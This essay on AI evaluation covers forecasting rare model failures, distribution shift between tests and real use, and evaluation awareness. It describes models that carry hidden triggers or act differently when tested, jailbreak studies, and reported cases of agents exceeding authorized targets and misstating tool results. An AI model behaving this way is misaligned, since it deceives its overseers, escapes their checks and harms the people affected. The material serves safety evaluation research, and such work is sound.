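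## Can failures too rare to appear in tests be forecast?

A pass/fail grade doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A model may refuse two harmful requests when an evaluator samples one answer to each, even if it would comply with one of them once in a hundred tries and with the other once in a trillion. If she knows these probabilities for the queries she tests, and the highest ones follow a regular pattern, she can extend the pattern to rarer queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on the company's Claude models.

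### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. This is the *p*(*x*) from the definition of a failure rate, applied to one type of failure. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. If the behavior is producing one exact sentence, she can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the sentence's tokens.

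Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches:

P(*p*(*x*) ≥ *Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n*.

The riskiest of *n* randomly drawn queries will have an elicitation probability of around *Q*(*n*). If the evaluator runs 1,000 tests, her highest result roughly estimates *Q*(1,000) and her tenth highest roughly estimates *Q*(100). For a deployment of a million queries she needs *Q*(1,000,000), which she can forecast in four steps.

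1. Convert each elicitation probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). A probability of 10⁻⁸ becomes −2.9, 10⁻⁴ becomes −2.2 and 10% becomes −0.8.
2. For each of the ten highest scores, record *S*(ψ), the share of queries that score at least that high. With 1,000 tests, this is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line through these ten points, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*. The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
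4. Set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score, which gives ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting back gives *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))).

Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use for the largest of many random values.

Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 harmful requests and sees only refusals. The tenth highest elicitation probability, which estimates *Q*(100), is 10⁻⁸, and the highest, which estimates *Q*(1,000), is 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries halved the exponent, and on a straight line every further tenfold increase halves it again. *Q*(10,000) is then 10⁻² and *Q*(100,000) is 10⁻¹. She should expect one of the first 100,000 such requests to succeed about once in ten tries, although the most effective request she tested succeeds only about once in 10,000.

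### How accurate the forecasts were

In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They divided these into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used only the evaluation set to forecast how risky the riskiest deployment query would be. In a second group of experiments, they varied the developer's instructions instead of the queries. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions and measured how likely Claude was to choose multiple-choice answers that favored gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

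The log-normal baseline, included for comparison, assumes that the scores of all queries follow a bell curve and estimates that curve from all the test scores, not only the ten highest. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest query, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
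| Share of queries above a risk threshold, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Risk under the riskiest instructions, multiple choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of instructions above a risk threshold, multiple choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, 72% were. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The Gumbel-tail forecast of the riskiest query was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers.

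The third row of the table concerns the chance that a deployment produces at least one harmful output, which is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*(*xᵢ*)) over all its queries. This can be high even if the probability for each query is low. If a deployment has a million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%.

Most of the misuse results count only one exact sentence as harmful, though a model could give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts that allow for other wordings on a smaller scale, by sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's elicitation probability were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast was also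 above 50% three times out of four.

All these deployments were small enough to simulate. The authors expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since that takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They did not test this, and they found that their forecasts overestimated more the further they extrapolated.

### Measuring elicitation probabilities more cheaply

Measuring a very small elicitation probability by sampling answers takes a lot of compute, which is why Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences. Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly. They make harmful answers more common by adding a vector to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output), then sample from this altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability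 under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and the weighted average estimates the original model's elicitation probability.

They also tested whether these estimates forecast the risk of unseen queries. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 queries, they accurately predicted the highest elicitation probability in the other 70%. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and they split it at random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings, but it is much weaker evidence that they carry over to new requests.

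Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, instead extrapolate from versions of a model that fail often. To make these versions, they compare the model before and after extra training that made a failure rarer, reverse the change in token probabilities that the training caused, and then exaggerate the reversal. They measure the failure rate of one such version, estimate how fast the logarithm of the rate changes with the size of the reversal, and use that slope to estimate the trained model's rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. For variants of one model with eight billion weights, about 1,000 graded outputs were enough to estimate rates as low as 10⁻⁵.

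This method also assumes a straight line, and in the paper's main example the line stops fitting just above the range used. The method measures how often a model fails on a given prompt, so a developer learns nothing from it about a dangerous prompt they have never tried.

### Why the line might be straight

The Gumbel-tail method rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. A central theorem is that if the distribution of the highest of many independent values settles into a stable shape as their number grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. The line in step 3 stays straight only for one of these, the Gumbel family.

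Jones and colleagues use an analogy to explain why the score of the riskiest of *n* queries might rise steadily with the logarithm of *n*. When developers train language models, the logarithm of the error on new text falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used, and taking the riskiest of *n* queries is a little like optimizing for *n* steps. Their data are better evidence than this analogy. When they estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many of the tails were roughly straight, though not all.

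*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the three families with a single number, ξ, which is positive for a heavy tail, negative for a tail with an upper limit, and zero for a Gumbel tail. In the example above, if the height and slope of the curve at 1,000 queries stay fixed, the riskiest of 100,000 queries succeeds about 10% of the time with ξ = 0, about 39% with ξ = 0.2, and about 2% with ξ = −0.2. An estimate of ξ from ten scores has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the evaluator can't distinguish these cases using the ten highest scores. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which fits tails to the severity of language models' errors, warns that its fitted values are "not a calibrated extrapolator".

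The forecast also requires deployment queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool. They studied attackers who don't adapt, but a real attacker who revises a prompt after each refusal soon draws from a riskier distribution than the one the evaluator sampled.

### A trigger outside the tail

Even if the test and deployment distributions are identical and the tail is perfectly straight for ordinary queries, the forecast can miss badly. Suppose an evaluator tests 10,000 harmful requests. The ten highest elicitation probabilities run from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸, so a tenfold increase in queries reduces the exponent by a tenth. For a deployment of a billion queries, five more tenfold steps, the line gives

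18 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 10.6,

so the riskiest query should have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹⁰·⁶, or one in 40 billion. Added up over all billion queries, the forecast chance of even one harmful output is below one in a billion.

Suppose the model has the trigger from the earlier example on priors, which appears in one request in a million and always makes the model comply. The 10,000 tests will almost certainly miss it. If they do, the ten highest scores and the forecast will be the same as for a model without the trigger. In deployment, the trigger would still make the model comply about 1,000 times.

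Choosing a better curve can't fix this, because the two models have identical test scores. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger, the evaluator would need as many tests as the 3/*n* bound requires for that failure rate without a forecast. Extrapolation saves her tests only when there is a gradual transition from ordinary behavior to failure. A trigger that works by degrees would meet this condition, because prompts that partly resemble it would raise the highest test scores and therefore the forecast.

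### Rare kinds of queries in practice

Deliberate triggers are an extreme case, and the same error arises whenever deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query that the tests lack. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show this by splitting the error of a Gumbel-tail forecast into parts. For the riskiest deployment query,

forecast score − actual score ≈ *T* + *C* − *G*.

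*T* is noise from the evaluator's random draw of queries. It tends to be positive when she fits the line to ten scores, which agrees with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were more often too high than too low. *C* comes from the curvature of the tail, and is negative if the tail is heavier than the line implies. *G* is zero unless deployment contains a rare, risky kind of query missing from the tests, in which case it makes the forecast too low. The upward bias from *T* can't serve as a safety margin, because its size is unrelated to *G*'s.

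Schwarzer and Niekum told a small model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts designed to extract it. Repeating the experiments on dangerous substances would have meant releasing hazardous material. An algorithm had optimized 0.32% of the password prompts against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one, and the forecasts were too low, as intended.

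Their results on real prompts are more worrying, because nobody designed those prompts to defeat the method. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

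One likely reason for the difference from Jones and colleagues' results is that a single language model following a fixed set of instructions wrote all the misuse queries for a given substance, so the queries were probably much alike. Real users have many different aims, and a few of them may write prompts unlike anyone else's.

To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. However, the training sets contained the rare kind of prompt, and the tests covered only kinds of prompt used in training. A developer can use this method for risky kinds of query she already knows about,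 but she could also test those directly.

### Searching for the trigger

An evaluator who suspects an unknown trigger can search for it instead of waiting for random tests to hit it. A few months before the Gumbel-tail paper, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top choice on random inputs. They used very small language models, with one to four layers. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these by running about four billion inputs, then allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

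One approach was importance sampling over inputs, the technique that Angell and colleagues later applied to outputs. The evaluator searches for inputs that raise the target token's score, samples mostly from those, and scales down each hit to correct for this oversampling. If an input is sampled 1,000 times as often as it would normally occur, a hit on it counts as one thousandth of a hit. The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on random inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare token, all without searching for a triggering input.

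Importance sampling did better, and both approaches beat random testing. But importance sampling depends on finding an input that triggers the output, and Wu and Hilton describe a model for which this is infeasible. The model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse, so no search will find an input that gives a chosen output. The output's probability is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem without any cryptography. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no triggering input and the estimate falls to zero, which an evaluator could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe. Extrapolation from activations tends to overestimate instead.

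Wu and Hilton hoped that such methods could eventually expose a model that behaves well only during training. An evaluator would choose a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some small chance, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output under it. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and argued that methods that examine a model's internals are the most promising. A search over prompts would probably find a trigger as simple as a year. If the trigger were a long random password, the evaluator would need a method that can estimate the probability without producing an example. Wu and Hilton tested a method of this kind, but it was less accurate than their other approach, even on models with four layers or fewer.

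## What do test results say when real use differs from the tests?

The 3/*n* bound and the Gumbel-tail forecast both assume that users' prompts come from the distribution the evaluator sampled. In practice the two distributions always differ somewhat, which is called distribution shift, and the evaluator needs to know how much of her result still holds despite it.

### How use departs from tests

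After an evaluator writes her tests, people ask about newer events, or a school buys the product and thousands of children start using it. Tasks also get longer. A test may grade one answer to one question, while a user asks the model to repair a program by running commands for several hours, and the model's input at each step depends on its earlier actions. In a July 2026 post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI writes that an evaluation is most useful if it reflects both the mix and the length of real tasks.

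Users also adapt, and they share wordings that get past a refusal. A prompt can therefore become common because it makes the model fail, whereas a change in the topics users ask about has no particular tendency to expose the model's weak points.

The mix of requests also changes while a model is in service. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked weekly rates of 20 types of misbehavior in OpenAI's ChatGPT. For the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in users' requests did not cause all of the variation.

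### The density-ratio bound

These shifts change how often each input occurs. They don't change what a fixed model does with a given input, as long as "input" includes everything the model receives. So the failure probability *p*(*x*) is the same in tests and in use. Write *q*(*x*) for the probability of input *x* in the tests and *u*(*x*) for its probability in use, and let *W* be the largest value of the density ratio *u*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The failure rate in use is then

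Σ *u*(*x*) *p*(*x*) = Σ [*u*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) *p*(*x*) ≤ *W* Σ *q*(*x*) *p*(*x*).

The last sum is the failure rate in the tests. So if no input is more than *W* times as likely in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most *W* times the rate in the tests.

If a model passes all 10,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its test failure rate is 0.03%. With *W* = 100, the limit for real use is 3%, or up to 30 million failures in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to 0.03% would take a million tests without a failure.

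A model can fail much more often in real use than in tests if the tests include too few of the tasks it fails on. Suppose tasks involving tools make up 0.1% of the tests and 10% of real use. If the model fails on 30% of the tool tasks and on nothing else, its failure rate is 0.03% in the tests and 3% in use. Only about ten tasks in a set of 10,000 tests would involve tools, so passing all the tests is weak evidence about such tasks. The evaluator could fix this by making 10% of her tests tool tasks.

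Long tasks make *W* grow quickly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step the message or tool result that reaches the model is up to 1.3 times as likely in use as in the tests, given everything before it. The whole sequence can then be up to 1.3²⁰ (about 190) times as likely. Users who adapt to the model can increase *W* even more. If a prompt that defeats the model appears once in a million tests and attackers use it in one of every hundred real requests, *W* is at least 10,000. The limit of 0.03% then becomes at least 300%, which gives no information.

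The bound is also useless if real use includes inputs that the tests could never produce, because *q*(*x*) is then zero and the ratio is infinite. The evaluator can still get a bound by counting all those inputs as failures. If 5% of real requests are in languages that she left out, and the ratio is at most 1 for everything else, the failure rate in use is at most 0.03% + 5%. More tests in the languages she included cannot bring this bound below 5%. Giving every possible input some chance of being tested doesn't help either. If she drew 20-token prompts uniformly at random, each would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a prompt that makes up one in a billion real requests would have a density ratio of 10⁹¹.

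To calculate *W*, the evaluator would have to know how likely each input is in real use, in which case she could draw her tests from real use directly. So *W* is normally an inductive assumption, and passing more tests does not support it. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing for inferences that, like this one, go beyond the sampled population. The evaluator states the conditions the inference needs, collects evidence for and against each, and narrows her claim to what the evidence supports. For example, she might claim a failure rate only for English conversations without tools.

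### Identically trained models that differ under shift

The density-ratio bound describes the worst case. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined whether a model that behaves well on familiar inputs will usually behave about as well on unfamiliar ones. They did this by training the same model many times. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

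The researchers trained copies of each model, changing only the random seed, which fixes random choices in training such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies scored alike on held-out data, then stress-tested them on different kinds of input. Fifty copies of an image classifier correctly classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the damaged ones. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on 300 million images, showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with very low contrast.

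Copies with similar average scores can behave differently on individual inputs. The 50 copies were almost equally accurate on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show objects in varied settings. But a typical pair of copies disagreed on 51% of those images, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in other fields. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test set. They also trained five copies of the language model BERT and adapted each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions were 96.0% to 96.5% accurate. But when a sentence could link "he" or "she" to a profession, some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between their choices and the real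 share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

The copies of the model failed in different ways, whereas misleading training data alone should have made them all fail in the same way. The data and the held-out score therefore did not determine what the model would do on unfamiliar inputs, which was left to chance. The copies are real examples of Goodman's rival hypotheses, which fit all the evidence but disagree elsewhere.

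Those models are small and old, and most of them only sort inputs into categories. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment on language models with a billion weights. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three models that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. Then they sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's refusals. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely the prompts that worked on one matched those that worked on the other.

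| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining text only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Retraining on the same text changed the pattern of failures almost as much as training on different text. Repeating a run with its original seed did not restore the pattern either, because differences in hardware and software produced a model that agreed with the original barely more than one retrained with a new seed did.

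A correlation of 0.811 is still high. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often defeated one model, a model trained in another run on the same text failed on them only about 7% less often. But the most effective attack often changed. Among 91 general-purpose ways of phrasing an attack, the one that worked best on one model also worked best on a copy with new pretraining in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety training differed. A developer who retrains a model therefore has a fair idea of how vulnerable the new version will be, but shouldn't expect it to have the same weak points.

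It's unclear how much of this applies to the largest models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones did not. But rare words converged less reliably than common ones, so scale may help least with unusual inputs, where evaluators most need it. In the jailbreak study, the effect of sharing a pretraining run was slightly smaller at a billion weights than at 150 or 300 million, but that range is too narrow to reveal a trend.

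Later training also adds variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes training an existing model further on the same data with five different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the seeds.

### Tests drawn from real conversations

Since an evaluator can't count on good behavior carrying over to unfamiliar inputs, the obvious remedy is to make the tests resemble real use. OpenAI researchers described evaluations built from user traffic in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues, also at OpenAI, later compared forecasts from this method with what happened after release. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the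 next reply, and another model grades it for each of 20 types of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

This method keeps *W* small if next month's conversations resemble last month's. Real conversations also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 from conversations with GPT-5.2. Here are six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

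| Type of misbehavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

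The last row shows the worst forecast, which was too low by a factor of 21. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because some misbehaviors are hundreds of times as common as others, and getting the common ones roughly right produces a high correlation.

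A harder comparison for the simulation is with a forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It did better in the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of them. The simulation's forecasts were not strictly made in advance, because the team improved its procedure after GPT-5.4's release and redid the forecasts before looking at the results.

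OpenAI's usual tests for such content consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across three releases, a rate that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases and the usual tests in seven. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, the failure rate on the test prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them don't necessarily show how often a new model fails in real use.

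Williams and colleagues also measured the effect of distribution shift separately from the faults of their simulation. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own users and from GPT-5.2's users, so that only the conversations differed. If the simulation had otherwise been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The larger errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the live product, including how the simulation handled tools. The shift in ordinary ChatGPT conversations between these releases, three months apart, therefore had a modest effect on the 20 rates. The data left out business customers, programmers who use the model through their own software, and conversations with attached files.

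An older sample is less accurate but still useful. When the team used WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Outside researchers, who have no access to OpenAI's logs, can run this version.

Tasks with tools are harder to reproduce, because an action such as deleting a file changes what happens next. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk the harms that the evaluator wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. A third model, shown a real session and a simulated one, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator didn't have this extra information, the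 figure was 11.6%.

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, forecasts that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. It also gives a median error of 1.2 for simulations of disallowed content. OpenAI obtained that number by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, so it measures how accurate the simulation is and excludes the effect of any shift in use. The report adds that OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the outcome because it had since changed the procedure.

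### Staged release as sampling

A developer can also sample from the deployment distribution itself, by releasing the model to a few users first. Suppose customers will make a million requests a day, and she gives the model to a random 1% of customers. After 30 days she has 300,000 real requests. If none caused a failure, her upper limit on the failure rate is one in 100,000, or ten failures a day after a full release. She then extends the release to 10% of customers. After another 30 days without a failure, the limit is one in a million, or one failure a day.

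This calculation needs no *W*, but it depends on choosing the customers at random. Volunteers and employees use a model differently from other people. OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding sessions predicted that GPT-5.6 would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' actual use then showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI cautions that these results don't directly measure the risk outside the company, because employees and outside users use the model differently.

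Even in a random group, several requests from the same customer count as fewer independent tests than the same number from different customers, like rewordings of one prompt. The monitor can also miss failures, just as a grader can. If the developer changes the model's instructions partway through, the earlier requests are evidence about a slightly different system. Attackers may also need more than 30 days to find a method that works.

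Collecting this evidence means letting real failures happen. If the developer notices the first failure at once and withdraws the model, only one failure occurs, however high the failure rate is. One failure is acceptable if it is a rude reply, but not if it is a harm that must not happen even once.

### New uses and harms that must not happen once

In past conversations, people were using an older model and mostly asked for things it could do. If a new model can run a small company's accounts unattended, its users will send requests that appear in no log, and the density ratio for those requests is infinite. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that forecasts stay accurate after such a jump in what models can do. A staged release reaches new uses only after people have thought of them, which may be long after the release is complete.

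Even a large sample can miss very rare behavior. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new types of misalignment and found none. They had calculated beforehand that finding none would rule out any type that occurs in more than about one in 35,000 replies, provided the search catches every type that appears at least ten times and there are no more than ten new types. They give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. They suggest sampling risky conversations more often, a form of importance sampling, but this can't help if the failure needs a type of request that the old conversations don't contain.

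Developers often learn about such requests from incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without the released product's safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

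A developer can't wait for a catastrophe to happen and has to test for something that would come before it. OpenAI argues in the GPT-5.6 report that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it has placed safeguards along the whole chain. Each early step should be more common than the final harm and therefore easier to measure. But multiplying the steps' success rates can underestimate the chance of harm, just as multiplying the failure rates of a model and its filter can, because an attacker who gets past one safeguard is probably more likely than average to get past the next.

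## What if the model can tell a test from real use?

A language model could come much closer to being grue than an emerald, which has the same color whether or not a gemologist looks at it. Test prompts are often recognizable, so a model that has learned to spot them could behave one way for evaluators and another for users. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* for a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it, or its tendency to say so.

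A given input still has the same failure probability *p*(*x*) in tests and in real use, so the problem lies in which inputs evaluators send. A model that can recognize tests can fail on exactly the inputs that don't look like tests, which evaluators never try.

Awareness also weakens her best defense against Goodman's rival hypotheses. If she suspects that a model's behavior depends on the date, she can put another date in the prompt. But if she suspects that it depends on being tested, any check she runs is itself a test. She can only change the cues that might give the test away, such as an implausible story or a tool that returns made-up data, and she has to guess which cues matter.

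### How far the two failure rates can differ

There is still a limit to how misleading her tests can be, and it depends on how well anything could tell test inputs from real ones. Let *q*(*x*) again be the probability of input *x* in the tests and *u*(*x*) its probability in use. The failure rate in use minus the failure rate in the tests is

Σ [*u*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)] *p*(*x*).

Inputs that are less likely in use than in the tests contribute negative terms or zeros, so leaving them out can only increase the sum. Since *p*(*x*) is at most 1, the difference is at most

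*V* = Σ [*u*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)], summing over the inputs with *u*(*x*) > *q*(*x*).

This is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no input in common. Swapping *u* and *q* gives the same *V*, so the failure rate in the tests can't exceed the rate in use by more than *V* either.

Now take a detector that receives equal numbers of test inputs and real ones and has to sort them. Its best strategy is to choose whichever distribution makes the input more likely. The share it gets right is

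½ Σ max(*q*(*x*), *u*(*x*)) = ½ (1 + *V*),

because the maximum is *q*(*x*) plus the excess of *u*(*x*) over *q*(*x*) wherever there is one. So if the best possible detector is right 50.5% of the time, *V* is 0.01 and the two failure rates can differ by at most one percentage point. If it is right 75% of the time, they can differ by 50 points.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a toy example that matches the second case. A robot must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts in real use. A detector that labels layouts without guardrails as real and the rest as tests is right about every test and half of the real layouts, or 75% overall. A robot that crosses safely only when it sees guardrails passes all 1,000 tests and fails in half of real use, the full gap of 50 points.

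Even in the first case, one percentage point is a lot when failures are rare. After 10,000 passed tests, the upper limit on the failure rate in use would be 0.03% + 1%, which would allow about ten million failures in a billion uses. Keeping the extra term down to 0.03% would require that even the best detector be right no more than 50.015% of the time. Confirming this for just one detector would take about 30 million labeled examples, and a different detector might still do better. When OpenAI had a model compare simulated coding sessions with real ones, the model did no better than guessing, but that result covers only one detector.

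The bound describes the worst case, in which the model always fails on inputs that are more typical of use and never on the others. A real model might be far from this worst case. A model's failures can also be used to detect real use. If a model fails on 30% of real inputs and 10% of test inputs, someone who sees an equal mix of the two and calls every failure real and every success a test will be right 60% of the time. So a large gap in behavior is possible only if something in the inputs distinguishes tests from real use, whether or not the model's output mentions it.

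The cues can also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps adds a distance of at most 0.01, given everything before it, the distance between whole test sessions and whole real ones can reach 1 − 0.99²⁰, which allows a gap of about 18 percentage points.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

The lava example illustrates a theorem that Santos-Grueiro published in February 2026. He calls a test procedure that lets the evaluator observe a finite set of interactions with the model an *evaluation regime*. A *hypothesis* about the model specifies how it would behave in every possible interaction, including those outside the regime. A model is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on a signal that carries some information about whether it is being tested. The signal can be weak, such as a difference in formatting. Two hypotheses are *indistinguishable* if they give every possible test record the same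 probability.

Besides the finite number of observations, the theorem needs two assumptions:

- The space of hypotheses is rich enough to contain two that agree on every tested interaction and differ elsewhere.
- Hypotheses in this space can make behavior depend on a signal correlated with testing.

So no test in the regime can single out the true hypothesis. In the proof, the probability of a test record is a product of factors for the evaluator's choices and factors for the model's replies. The evaluator's factors don't depend on which hypothesis is true, and the model's are equal under both because the hypotheses agree on every tested interaction. Every test record is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, however many times the tests are repeated.

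The proof depends almost entirely on the first assumption. It would hold without any signal, much as the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem guarantees a function that passes every test and fails elsewhere. The signal makes such a failure more plausible, because a model that misbehaves only outside the tests then needs to have learned just one distinction, where otherwise it would need something like a memorized list of test prompts.

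Santos-Grueiro also bounds the difference in behavior by √(2*I*), where *I* is the mutual information between the signal and the regime, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In the lava example this bound is 66 points, looser than the 50 points from total variation. Both bounds shrink to zero as the cues disappear.

The result is conditional, and he denies that it makes behavioral tests uninformative, since they still find failures and measure how well a model complies within the regime. He doesn't claim that any model intends to deceive. His definition covers both a model that has merely overfitted to the test format and one that behaves differently because this serves some other goal, and the tests can't distinguish the two. To show that such a model can exist, he trained a small language model that complied fully when a prompt openly signaled an evaluation and behaved differently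 when the same intent was only implicit. Like Arvan's argument, though, the theorem doesn't show how likely a given model is to be of this type.

### How often models recognize tests

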